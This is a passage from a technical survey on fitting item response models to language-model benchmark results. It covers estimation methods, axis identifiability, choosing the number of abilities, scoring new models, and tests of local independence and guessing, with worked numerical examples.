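The basic response model also needs marks of 0 or 1, and some benchmarks award scores in between. Maia Polo and colleagues convert them with a threshold c, chosen separately for each part of the benchmark. A score Y becomes 1 if Y ≥ c and 0 otherwise, and c is the value for which

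Σ Y ≈ the number of scores with Y ≥ c.

Both averages are taken over all the items in that part and all the language models used for calibration. For example, the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 have an average of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 turns the five highest scores into 1 and the rest into 0, so the average is still 0.5.

This preserves the average over the whole group but not each language model's average. With the same threshold, a model that scores 0.45 on every item drops to an average of 0, and one that scores 0.55 on every item rises to 1. The rule therefore works best where scores are already close to 0 or 1.

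Items that every language model passes, or every one fails, must be removed. If all the marks on an item are 1, the likelihood keeps rising as β falls, so no finite difficulty fits best, and the marks contain no information about α. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, along with unanswered ones, which reduced their safety benchmarks from 5,255 items to 5,067. Krumdick and colleagues repeat the check for every calibration set, since an item whose marks vary across 65 language models may be constant across the 55 used in a particular fit. If they need a prediction for a constant item, they predict the unanimous result.

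### The log-likelihood and its gradients

Let u be the mark of language model m on item i, and let p = σ(α·θ − β) be its predicted chance of success. The log-likelihood of the whole matrix is

ℓ = Σ [u log p + (1 − u) log(1 − p)],

summed over all observed marks. A right answer contributes log p and a wrong one log(1 − p). Both are negative, and they are close to zero when the prediction was confident and correct.

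To increase ℓ, an optimiser needs its gradient, the rate at which ℓ changes with each parameter. The derivative of one mark's term with respect to its log-odds is simply e = u − p, the residual. The chain rule then gives

∂ℓ/∂θ = Σ e α, summed over the items that the language model took,

∂ℓ/∂α = Σ e θ, summed over the language models that took the item,

∂ℓ/∂β = −Σ e, with the same sum.

An unexpected right answer has a large positive residual. It moves the language model's estimated abilities in the direction of the item's discrimination vector, moves that vector towards the abilities, and lowers the item's estimated difficulty. At the maximum, every gradient is zero. In a fit without priors, the residuals on each item therefore add up to zero, which means the expected number of right answers to the item equals the actual number.

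A standard normal prior on the abilities subtracts ½‖θ‖² from the objective for each language model, which adds −θ to the first gradient.

The three items from the earlier example can illustrate one step. Suppose a language model solves the equation, gets the capital wrong and gets the treaties right. The item parameters keep their earlier values, and the model's abilities start at (0, 0).

| Item | α | β | Mark u | Chance p | Residual e | e × α |
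| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equation | (1.5, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.75, 0) |
| Capital | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | (0, −0.75) |
| Treaties | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | (0.73, 0.73) |
| Gradient | | | | | | (1.48, −0.02) |

The prior adds nothing to the gradient here because θ is zero. With a step size of 0.2, the abilities move to (0.30, 0.00), and the likelihood of the three marks rises from 0.067 to 0.101. With more steps, the abilities converge to (0.88, −0.12), where the gradients from the marks and the prior cancel.

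A joint fit also updates the items. The same mark on the treaties changes β by −0.2 × 0.73, from 1 to 0.85. It doesn't change α, because the gradient for α is e × θ and θ is still zero. A fit therefore can't start with every ability and discrimination at zero, because the gradients for both would be zero and only the difficulties would ever change. Starting all the coordinates at the same value also fails. If each language model's first and second abilities are equal, and so are each item's first and second discriminations, the gradients are also equal and the two abilities never separate. Fits with several abilities therefore need unequal starting values, usually random ones.

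### Items that separate the language models perfectly

Suppose four language models have abilities −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 on a single scale. The two stronger models get an item right and the two weaker ones get it wrong. If the item's difficulty is 0 and its discrimination is a, the likelihood of these four results is σ(a)²σ(a/2)². That is 0.21 at a = 1, 0.75 at a = 4 and 0.9999 at a = 20. As a grows, the curve approaches a step between the weaker and stronger pairs, which would give all four results a probability of 1. The likelihood always increases with a, so the optimiser keeps raising a until it reaches its iteration limit.

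Infinite discriminations are more common with several abilities, because the boundary between passing and failing can then tilt. With 12 language models on one scale, a cut-off can reproduce only 24 of the 4,096 possible patterns of passes and fails. With five abilities, a flat boundary can reproduce 2,048 of them, provided the language models' positions have no special alignment. Half of the possible patterns would then give an item an infinite discrimination.

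A prior on the discrimination a keeps its estimate finite. A standard normal prior subtracts a²/2 from the log-likelihood, and the best value of a for the four language models above becomes 0.94. With 400 language models, 100 at each of the four abilities, it would be 5.8.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a log-normal prior on discrimination (its logarithm is normally distributed) and a normal prior on the intercept. To measure the priors' effect, they fitted the 2PL separately to two halves of their language models and took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half. Without priors, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so many of the highest estimates were due to chance in the sample of models. With priors, the figures were 68% and 76%.

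A log-normal prior also forces discriminations to be positive. That suits a separate fit to each benchmark, but it would be awkward in a joint fit with several abilities, where a higher value of one ability can raise the chance of a correct answer on most items but lower it on others. A normal prior centred near zero allows both positive and negative discriminations.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses the weakest penalty in this literature, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ on squared abilities, slopes and intercepts. For an ability, this amounts to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1,000. The penalty does little more than prevent some numerical failures, but with over 6,000 language models in the matrix, the data can largely determine the estimates.

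### Fitting everything at once

The most direct method, joint maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, treats every ability and item parameter as an unknown number and searches for the values that maximise the likelihood multiplied by the priors. Krumdick and colleagues do this with up to 1,000 steps of L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and so takes better steps than plain gradient ascent.

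With the item parameters fixed, each language model's abilities are the coefficients of a separate logistic regression with d unknowns. With the abilities fixed, each item is a separate logistic regression with d + 1 unknowns. The likelihood for each regression has a single peak, so an optimiser can alternate between the two sets of regressions. The joint likelihood may have several peaks because α·θ is a product of unknowns. A fit that has stopped improving may therefore have missed the best solution, so it is sensible to compare fits from several starting points.

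Joint fitting takes little compute. Each pass calculates one dot product per mark, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of marks times d. A pass with five abilities takes roughly five times as much compute as a pass with one.

The statistical drawback is that the fit treats each estimated ability as exact when it estimates the item parameters. On a school test with 40 questions, the ability estimates are uncertain, and ignoring this can distort the item parameters. The abilities of a language model that has answered thousands of items are estimated much more precisely. Data are scarcer for the items, because each item's d + 1 parameters are estimated only from the models' marks on that item.

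Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, speed up joint fitting for a single ability. They use majorisation-minimisation, which replaces a difficult function with a simpler one that touches it at the current estimate and lies above it everywhere else. Any reduction in the simpler function is then guaranteed to reduce the original. Here the original function is −ℓ and the simpler one is a sum of squares. Each round has two parts:

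1. For every mark, calculate a working value: the current log-odds plus 4(u − p).
2. Fit aθ + b to the working values by least squares, updating first a, then b, then θ.

In the earlier example, the log-odds for the treaties started at −1 and the residual was 0.73, so the working value is −1 + 4 × 0.73 = 1.92. The factor is 4 because the maximum slope of a logistic curve with unit scale is 1/4. The updates for b and θ are short formulas, and the update for a is a least-squares problem in which a can't be negative. The amount of computation in each round is proportional to the number of observed marks.

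Qu and colleagues timed the method on six benchmarks of 541 to 12,032 items, with 2,211 language models. It was 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative. The largest benchmark had 22 times as many items as the smallest and took 104 times as long. Two general-purpose optimisers took 392 and 508 times as long on the largest benchmark as on the smallest.

Because negative discriminations are not allowed, an item on which stronger language models do worse gets a discrimination of exactly zero, the same as an uninformative item. Anyone auditing a benchmark therefore can't use the discrimination to tell the two apart. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* has a similar restriction, and 3,697 of its 14,042 MMLU items end up at zero. The difficulty of these items is undefined, because on a single scale difficulty is the intercept divided by the discrimination.

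The published results of Qu and colleagues cover only one ability. Their code includes a multidimensional version, but they leave its theory open because of rotational indeterminacy. The formulas for the working values would stay the same, except that α·θ − β would replace aθ + b.

### Neural estimators

Another way to fit everything at once is to let neural networks produce the parameters. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, call their version PSN-IRT. One network takes the identity of a language model and outputs its ability. A second takes the identity of an item and outputs four numbers: discrimination a, difficulty b, a floor c for lucky guesses and a ceiling f for items that even the best language models sometimes miss. A last layer without any weights of its own combines them:

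P(right) = c + (f − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

Training updates both networks together to minimise the average of −[u log P + (1 − u) log(1 − P)] over batches of marks. This average is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of marks.

The only information the networks receive about an item is its identity, encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1. The first layer therefore just looks up a row of numbers, as a table of parameters would. Unlike a table, the networks also have later layers whose weights are shared across items. This sharing ties the estimates for different items together and so works somewhat like a prior. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the identities with numerical representations of the text, prediction got slightly worse.

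PSN-IRT has to be retrained when new items are added, because the network has no input for an item it hasn't seen. It was also fitted to results from only 12 language models on 41,871 items, so it estimates four numbers per item from at most 12 marks. It predicted held-out marks better than the older estimators in that comparison, but with so few marks per item, the individual item parameters are hard to trust. PSN-IRT also gives each language model only one ability. A multidimensional version would need the first network to output a vector, and its axes would be as arbitrary as those of any other method.

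### Averaging over the abilities

Marginal maximum likelihood doesn't treat abilities as numbers to estimate alongside the items. It assumes that they come from a known population, usually a standard normal one, and averages over every value they might have. For one language model, the marginal likelihood is

∫ [Π pᵘ(1 − p)¹⁻ᵘ] φ(θ) dθ,

where the product runs over the items and φ is the density of the population. Only the item parameters remain unknown.

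The usual algorithm, expectation-maximisation, replaces the integral with a sum over a grid of possible abilities. Each round first calculates how probable each grid point is for each language model, given its marks and the current item parameters. It then refits every item by logistic regression, with the grid points as abilities and those probabilities as weights. No round can lower the marginal likelihood on the grid. Once the item parameters have converged, the analyst estimates each language model's abilities separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit their single-ability models by marginal likelihood and take the most probable ability for each language model.

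The grid becomes a problem when the model has several abilities, because the number of points grows exponentially. With 20 points per ability, two abilities need 20 × 20 = 400 points and d abilities need 20ᵈ. The last column of this table multiplies the number of points by 678,978, the number of marks for 134 language models on 5,067 items.

| Abilities (d) | Grid points | Terms per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
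| 1 | 20 | 14 million |
| 2 | 400 | 272 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | 5.4 billion |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 2.2 trillion |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹⁸ |

Random draws of ability vectors can replace the grid. The cost then depends on the number of draws, but the estimates become noisy.

Long benchmarks cause a second problem, even with one ability. After 5,067 items of discrimination 1, the uncertainty in a language model's ability could be as small as 0.03. Twenty grid points between −4 and 4 are 0.42 apart, so nearly all the probability falls on one point, and the sum approximates the integral poorly. Centring the grid on each language model's estimated ability avoids this. With so many items, though, the abilities are known so precisely that averaging over them changes little, and joint fitting gives similar answers with less computation.

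Qu and colleagues also ran mirt, a standard R package that uses EM. It converged on their two smallest benchmarks and failed on the four with 1,192 items or more. They attribute the failures to items with nearly constant or nearly identical marks. However, they describe a prior only for ability, and just starting values for the item parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put priors on the items and obtained usable fits for benchmarks of up to 1,318 items, so some of the failures may come from the missing priors rather than from EM itself.

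Markov chain Monte Carlo treats the item parameters as uncertain too. It produces a long series of complete parameter sets in which each set appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability (the likelihood multiplied by the prior, rescaled to add up to 1). In the simplest version, the algorithm proposes a small random change at each step. It accepts any change that raises the posterior, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the new posterior divided by the old. For the language model in the worked step, moving from (0, 0) to (0.30, 0.00) multiplies the posterior by 1.44, so the algorithm always accepts that move. It accepts the reverse move with probability 1/1.44, or 0.69.

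Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling estimates the full uncertainty in the parameters, including how errors in different parameters are correlated. It takes thousands of steps, and each step recalculates the probabilities of all the marks affected by the change in parameter values. Successive draws are also nearly the same, so a long series may contain few independent ones.

If the priors don't favour any particular axes, the series of draws can drift through rotated copies of the same solution, and the average of a language model's ability vector over all of them is zero. Rotation doesn't affect the averages of the predicted probabilities. To get meaningful ability estimates, an analyst must fix the axes in advance or rotate every draw to a common orientation afterwards.

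### Variational inference in tinyBenchmarks

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, q, and turns the problem back into optimisation. Typically q gives every parameter its own normal curve, with a mean and a spread to be found. The objective is

E[ℓ] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is the average log-likelihood over parameters drawn from q. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior. The gradient can be estimated from small random batches of marks, so the method can handle large matrices, although it has about twice as many numbers to optimise as joint fitting. The estimated spreads are usually too small, because separate normal distributions can't represent correlated errors.

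Maia Polo and colleagues used this method for *tinyBenchmarks*, with the priors

θ ~ N(μ_θ**1**, I/u_θ), α ~ N(μ_α**1**, I/u_α), β ~ N(μ_β, 1/u_β).

Here **1** is a vector of d ones, I is the identity matrix, and each u is a precision (the reciprocal of a variance). The three means have N(0, 10) priors, and the three precisions have Γ(1, 1) priors, which are distributions on positive numbers with mean 1.

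These second-level priors allow the strength of the first-level priors to be estimated from the data. If most items have similar discriminations, u_α rises and the fit pulls the discriminations of unusual items closer to the rest. Items that separate the language models perfectly get large but finite discriminations. Maia Polo and colleagues use the means of q as the final estimates and discard the spreads, so they treat the item parameters as exact in all later steps.

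### Fixing the axes

None of these estimators can determine the axes from the marks, because rotating the axes leaves every prediction unchanged. An analyst who wants unique parameter values has to add a rule that fixes the axes.

Echelon constraints fix the rotation of the ability axes by setting certain discriminations to zero. With d abilities, the analyst chooses d items. The first depends only on ability 1, the second only on abilities 1 and 2, and so on up to item d, which may depend on all of them. This sets d(d − 1)/2 discriminations to zero, or 10 for five abilities, which is the number of free choices in a rotation when the abilities are uncorrelated with equal variance. Each axis can still be reversed, so the analyst also requires the first item's discrimination on ability 1 to be positive, the second item's on ability 2, and so on.

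The axes depend on which items are chosen. If the equation comes first in the earlier example, its arrow becomes (1.5, 0) and ability 1 is mathematics. If the treaty question comes first, its arrow becomes (1.41, 0) and ability 1 is the mixture of mathematics and facts needed for that question. The predicted marks are the same either way. An item with weak or badly estimated discrimination is a poor choice because any error in its direction rotates the axes for every language model and every other item.

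A sparsity penalty can select the axes without requiring a choice of particular items. It subtracts λ Σ|α| from the objective, where the sum runs over all discriminations. Rotating the axes preserves an arrow's length but generally changes the sum of the absolute values of its components. For the equation's arrow, this sum is 1.5 on the original axes and 2.12 after the 45-degree turn. The totals for all three items are 5.0 and 5.66, so the penalty is smaller on the original axes, where two of the items need only one ability each.

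That preference depends on the mix of items. With three treaty questions instead of one, the totals would be 9.0 and 8.5, and the same penalty would favour the turned axes. The penalty finds the axes on which this benchmark looks simplest, and these may not correspond to separate skills. It also doesn't fix the order or signs of the abilities, so with five abilities there are still 3,840 equivalent solutions (120 orders times 32 choices of sign).

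Krumdick and colleagues put such a penalty on K, the vector of weights in their formula a(K·θ − δ). The penalty is ineffective in that form, because an optimiser can shrink K and δ and increase a in proportion, which moves the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction. Their main version, a(θ_g + K·θ − δ), prevents this because the general ability θ_g has a fixed weight of 1 inside the bracket. Neither version has a prior on a, but the main version has an extra term that rewards predictions from general ability alone, and this term limits a whenever θ_g sorts the language models imperfectly.

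If every ability and discrimination vector has a normal prior with mean zero and the same variance in all directions, the axes are not determined, because rotating all the vectors together changes neither the likelihood nor the prior density. The *tinyBenchmarks* priors are slightly less symmetric, because their means μ_θ**1** and μ_α**1** point in the direction where all coordinates are equal. Unless both means are zero, only rotations that keep this direction fixed remain free, which with five dimensions leaves 6 of the 10 rotational degrees of freedom. The scale is also only weakly determined, because doubling all abilities and halving all discriminations only requires different prior means and precisions, which themselves have broad priors. None of this affects the predictions in *tinyBenchmarks*, but the individual coordinates of its ability vectors have no fixed meaning.

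### Choosing the number of abilities

The number of abilities, d, has to be chosen before the model is fitted. It can't be chosen by comparing the likelihood of the calibration marks alone, because the highest achievable likelihood never falls as d rises.

We can choose d, the number of abilities, by validation, which means fitting the model once for each candidate value and keeping the value that best predicts marks held out of the training data. Maia Polo and colleagues do this for each benchmark, trying d = 2, 5, 10 and 15. They don't try d = 1, so their procedure can't show whether a model with several abilities predicts better than a model with one.

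The larger candidates have many parameters relative to some of the data. HELM Lite, one of the benchmarks, had results for only 30 language models, of which about 27 were available for training in each round. With 15 abilities, each item has 16 parameters and at most 27 marks. A flat boundary in 15 dimensions could perfectly separate about 84% of all possible patterns of 27 marks, so the priors determine much of the result. Validation guards against this only if the reserved marks are a fair test.

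The choice of which scores to hold out also matters. Holding out scattered scores tests whether the response model can predict missing scores for language models and items already in the data used to fit it. Holding out most of the scores for some language models tests whether it can describe new language models, which is closer to how people use *tinyBenchmarks*. A response model with a high d can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

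Krumdick and colleagues chose d by parallel analysis, without fitting the response model. They calculated the eigenvalues of the training matrix, which measure how much of the variation each successive pattern explains, and kept only the patterns whose eigenvalues exceeded the 95th percentile for random data of the same size. Three patterns met this threshold, so they set d to 3. In some settings, other values performed better in later tests, but the researchers kept d at 3 for their main results so that the test data would not influence the choice.

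### Scoring a new language model

Once the item parameters have been estimated, the analyst can score a new language model from its answers to only a few items. The analyst holds every α and β fixed and searches for the θ that best explains the new marks. This is a logistic regression with d unknown coefficients, in which each item's α supplies the inputs and −β is a fixed offset. The step worked out above, from (0, 0) to (0.30, 0.00), was a step of this kind. The calculation takes almost no time and doesn't change the scores of the language models already on the scale.

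Maia Polo and colleagues maximise the likelihood without a prior. That works with hundreds of answers, but a new language model that answers all of its first few items correctly has no finite ability estimate. Krumdick and colleagues want usable scores after as few as 16 items, so they add a prior whose mean and covariance come from the abilities of the calibrated language models. If two abilities usually rise together, evidence about one also changes the estimate of the other. The search starts from the average language model's abilities and runs for at most 100 steps.

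The same calculation gives the uncertainty in θ. Each item contributes information p(1 − p)ααᵀ, a d × d matrix that is largest when the new model has an even chance of answering correctly, and that carries information only along the direction of α. Adding these matrices to the inverse of the prior's covariance and inverting the total gives an approximate covariance for θ. For the language model estimated at (0.88, −0.12), the standard deviations are 0.79 and 0.75, compared with 1 and 1 under the prior alone, so three scored answers have reduced the uncertainty only a little. If α pointed the same way for every item, adding more items would not reduce the uncertainty in the perpendicular direction.

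These figures understate the uncertainty because they treat the frozen item parameters as exact. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* calculates the size of this effect for 22 language models on MMLU. The typical standard error of an ability estimate is 0.175 with the item parameters held fixed and 0.239 when their uncertainty is included.

### Answer probabilities and continuous scores

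A mark of 1 hides whether a language model was nearly certain or barely preferred the right option. On multiple-choice items, some systems reveal the probability they assign to each option, and the share that goes to the correct one is a number q between 0 and 1. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* puts q into the ordinary log-likelihood in place of u:

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p).

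The residual becomes q − p, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The expression is no longer the probability of anything observed, since q isn't the outcome of a yes-or-no event. It still gives sensible estimates if the average of q, for given abilities and item parameters, equals p. Statisticians call this approach quasi-likelihood. It also handles repeated answers. For example, three right answers in five attempts count as a mark of 0.6 with a weight of 5.

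Probabilities are less noisy than marks. If a probability q has average p, its variance is at most p(1 − p), the variance of a right-or-wrong mark with the same average, because q² is never larger than q when q is between 0 and 1. In the paper's simulations, which started with marks from 100 language models, adding probabilities from 50 more models made the item parameters slightly more precise than adding marks from another 100. Adding marks to a set of probabilities could make the estimates worse at first, because the method gives the noisier observations equal weight.

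The method's weak point is its requirement that both kinds of data have the same average. A language model that always gives the right option a probability of 0.6 has an average q of 0.6, but it answers every item correctly if it picks the most probable option. This effect appears in the application to MMLU, which combines probabilities for 6,487 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard with marks for 79 from HELM. For the 22 language models in both sets, the marks tended to give higher abilities than the probabilities did. The method also has only a single ability, fitted separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and extending it to several abilities is future work.

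Summaries, translations and other free text usually get a continuous score from a formula or from another language model acting as judge. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, model such a score directly, without a threshold. They assume that it follows a normal distribution with

mean μ = σ(θ − b) and variance kμ(1 − μ).

The mean is the Rasch curve. The variance is k times that of a right-or-wrong mark with the same mean, so it is largest at μ = 0.5 and shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1. A normal distribution can extend outside the range from 0 to 1, but the shrinking variance limits how much.

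The parameters can be estimated without iterative fitting. The difficulty b of an item with average score s is log((1 − s)/s), so an average of 0.3 gives b = 0.85. The noise k is the sum of squared differences between the scores and their predicted means μ, divided by the sum of μ(1 − μ). When scores fall in a narrow range, as they do for some measures of word overlap, Balkır and colleagues first stretch the averages to fill the range from 0 to 1.

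The shortcut for difficulty is accurate only when the language models have similar abilities. When abilities are widely spread, it estimates difficulties too close to zero. For example, two models with abilities −2 and 2 have expected scores of 0.05 and 0.73 on an item of difficulty 1. These scores average 0.39, so the formula returns a difficulty of 0.45 instead of 1.

The method also uses one k for a whole dataset, so every item has the same discrimination, and it removes items on which stronger language models score lower. This is enough to rank language models on one scale. Giving each item its own discrimination vector would mean replacing θ − b with α·θ − β and returning to an iterative fit, which again needs priors and fixed axes.

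## What the model assumes about questions and language models

Fitting the formula produces abilities and difficulties for any table of marks, even one that the formula describes badly. The formula and its likelihood make seven assumptions about the items, the answer key and the language models, and no benchmark meets all of them exactly. Some violations only make the estimates look more precise than they are, while others change what an ability means.

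### Answers are independent once the abilities are known

The likelihood multiplies the chances of separate marks. This is correct only under local independence, which means that once θ is known, the result on one item gives no information about the result on another. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes the condition as

p(y₁, …, y_J | θ) = Π p(y_i | θ).

Language models usually answer each item in a fresh session, so one answer can't influence the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this isn't enough to make the answers independent given θ, because two items may share a factor that θ leaves out. For example, reading-comprehension benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage, and a language model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong even if it usually reads well.

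Such dependence makes ability estimates look too precise. Suppose a language model has an even chance of answering each of 20 items correctly, and each item has discrimination 1. Each answer adds 0.25 to the information about the model's ability, and a standard normal prior adds 1, so the total is 6 and the standard deviation is 0.41. If the items are really five passages with four questions each, and the four answers on a passage always agree, the 20 answers provide only as much information as five, and the standard deviation should be 0.67. Duplicated items have the same effect, and in a fit with several abilities, a large group of near-copies can look like a separate ability.

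Yen's Q3 tests whether items are still correlated after accounting for what the response model predicts. The analyst fits the response model, subtracts the predicted chance of a correct answer from each mark, and correlates the remainders for two items across all language models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for five benchmarks with 3,467 to 4,680 language models each, using a response model with one ability and a guessing floor. The average correlation was between 0.002 and 0.011. After adjustment for that average, the correlation exceeded 0.20 for 0.2% of item pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 2.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat popular falsehoods.

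The average correlation is weak evidence, because estimating abilities from the same marks pushes it towards zero anyway. The small share of large correlations is better evidence. But TruthfulQA's 627 items form about 196,000 pairs, so a rate of 2.1% would still mean about 4,100 dependent pairs.

Dependence can also follow a pattern across many items. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues looked for such patterns by using the distance-based response model introduced earlier to place language models and items on a two-dimensional map. They used the marks of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Items that lay close together on the map often had the same correct answer.

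One BBH task, Web of Lies, has 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". The language model BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse, so both scored about 50%. For either model, one mark on a "Yes" item predicts all the others, which local independence rules out. To measure this pattern, Luo and colleagues checked how often an item's ten nearest neighbours in its task shared its correct answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Yes/No items scored 0.96, and items with lettered options scored 0.37.

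Part of the pattern comes from how answers are scored. In a separate experiment with 18 language models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and scored either the probability of each option's letter or the probability of its full text. Scoring letters instead of full text raised the agreement by 0.09, or by 0.06 without the weakest language model. But a fixed preference for one letter doesn't explain everything. After the researchers reassigned the letters, the language models chose the same option as before 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time.

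Luo and colleagues then gave each language model a separate effect for each correct answer, which changed the ranking a great deal. A variant of Phi-3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 right answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. The Phi-3 variant ranked 396th and the DeepSeek model 344th when the score included the answer effects, compared with 814th and 97th when it left them out.

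The second ranking may not be fairer. In the four-benchmark experiment, removing letter effects moved the ranking further from the one based on option texts, and the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 language models. Answer effects also don't account for all the leftover structure. In a group of 100 language models, adding the map to effects for each task and answer reduced the average log loss on held-out marks from 0.354 to 0.332.

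An item response model with several abilities can represent a language model's tendency to answer "Yes". One coordinate of θ would measure the tendency, with positive discriminations on items whose correct answer is "Yes" and negative ones on items whose correct answer is "No". The answers would then be closer to independent given θ, but one of the "abilities" would be this tendency rather than a skill.

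### Strength in one ability offsets weakness in another

Because α·θ is a sum, a surplus of one ability can always make up for a shortage of another. Psychometricians call this a compensatory model. The main alternative multiplies a separate chance for each ability:

P(correct) = Π σ(θ_k − b_k).

*Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) contrasts a sum, where either skill alone can make success likely, with a product, where a test-taker needs both. The item about the years between two treaties plausibly needs both, since subtraction only helps if the language model has the right dates. The table compares the two formulas for this item. The sum has α = (1, 1) and β = 1, as before, and the product has a difficulty of −0.38 on each ability, which gives the balanced language model in the first row an even chance.

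| Abilities | Chance with a sum | Chance with a product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| (2, −1) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| (4, −3) | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The two formulas give nearly the same results unless a language model's abilities are very uneven. If abilities rise and fall together across language models, few rows of the response matrix help distinguish the formulas, and choosing one over the other hardly affects predictions.

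Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested the assumption on ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 items in eight planning tasks. They ran 11 language models in up to three ways: answering directly, reasoning first, or working with a scratchpad. Each combination counted as a separate test-taker. They compared the fits by held-out loss and by two criteria that penalise extra parameters:

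AIC = 2k − 2ℓ and BIC = k ln n − 2ℓ,

where k is the number of parameters, ℓ the maximised log-likelihood and n the sample size. Lower values are better for all three.

| | Held-out loss | AIC | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ability | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two abilities, sum | 0.353 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two abilities, product | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 |

The product does clearly better than the sum, but the sum in this comparison is much weaker than the standard formula. Its log-odds are θ₁ + θ₂ − d, with the same weight on both abilities for every item. Only the total θ₁ + θ₂ affects a prediction, so this is the Rasch model with its single ability split into two parts. Huang and colleagues didn't include a sum with a discrimination vector for each item, which could let some tasks depend mainly on one ability and others on the other. Their result is good evidence against a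 single Rasch ability on these tasks, but little evidence about compensation in the two-parameter multidimensional model.

The BIC is also weaker evidence for two abilities than it looks. The gap between the published AIC and BIC corresponds to n = 9, and with n = 10 or more the model with one ability would have a better BIC than the model with two.

A stricter version of the "both skills" idea treats each skill as either present or absent. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which needs both addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills succeeds with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Anyone else succeeds with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. An opposite version, for items that can be solved in several ways, requires only one of the skills. For both versions, someone must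 list in advance the skills each item requires, which is difficult for a benchmark with thousands of items.

### Weak language models can't guess

A language model that picks at random among four options has a 25% chance of answering any item correctly, easy or hard. The two-parameter formula can't describe this on a single scale. For three Rasch items with difficulties −2, 0 and 2, an ability of −1.7 gives the right average of 0.25, but the separate chances are 0.57, 0.15 and 0.02. The guesser will actually solve the hard item a quarter of the time, and the fit can only account for these successes by raising the guesser's estimated ability or flattening the item's curve. Guessing therefore tends to reduce the estimated discrimination of hard multiple-choice items.

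The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c to the 2PL, and the four-parameter model (4PL) also adds a ceiling d, as the formula in PSN-IRT does.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the whole series, from one parameter per item to four, on eight safety benchmarks. Five test whether a language model refuses harmful requests, and the other three test over-refusal, health-related requests and truthfulness. The data are the marks described earlier, for 192 language models on 5,067 items. All the answers came through one online service, with the temperature set to zero to minimise variation in the output.

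They fitted one-ability models to each benchmark separately, using results from about 170 language models. In a separate analysis of all eight benchmarks together, they rejected a single ability. The table gives each criterion minus its value for the 2PL, so a negative number favours the alternative.

| Benchmark | 1PL AIC | 1PL BIC | 3PL AIC | 3PL BIC | 4PL AIC | 4PL BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
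| AdvBench | +1,005 | −632 | +1,132 | +2,772 | +2,834 | +6,113 |
| HarmBench | +615 | −304 | −60 | +863 | +895 | +2,741 |
| SORRY-Bench | +1,088 | −280 | +450 | +1,821 | +1,090 | +3,832 |
| Do-Not-Answer | +903 | −1,560 | +1,066 | +3,532 | +3,284 | +8,217 |
| AHB | +578 | −1,539 | +603 | +2,723 | +2,049 | +6,289 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | +787 | −3,319 | +2,880 | +6,990 | +5,756 | +13,975 |
| Health-ORSC | +748 | +125 | +183 | +809 | +400 | +1,652 |
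| TruthfulQA | +460 | −2,089 | +1,554 | +4,106 | +2,997 | +8,102 |

The 2PL has a lower (better) AIC than the one-parameter model (1PL, or Rasch) on all eight benchmarks, but the 1PL has the lower BIC on seven. The two criteria differ only in their penalty per parameter. On AdvBench, fitting 520 separate discriminations raises 2ℓ by 2,045. This gain exceeds the AIC penalty of 2 per parameter (1,040 in total) but not the BIC penalty of ln n per parameter (about 5.15 here, or roughly 2,680 in total).

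Fonseca Rivera and colleagues follow AIC because the estimated discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark and a likelihood-ratio test rejects equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. Their choice is reasonable, though noisy estimates would vary even if the true values were equal. The BIC result is a useful warning that 170 language models provide little information about each of several hundred discriminations.

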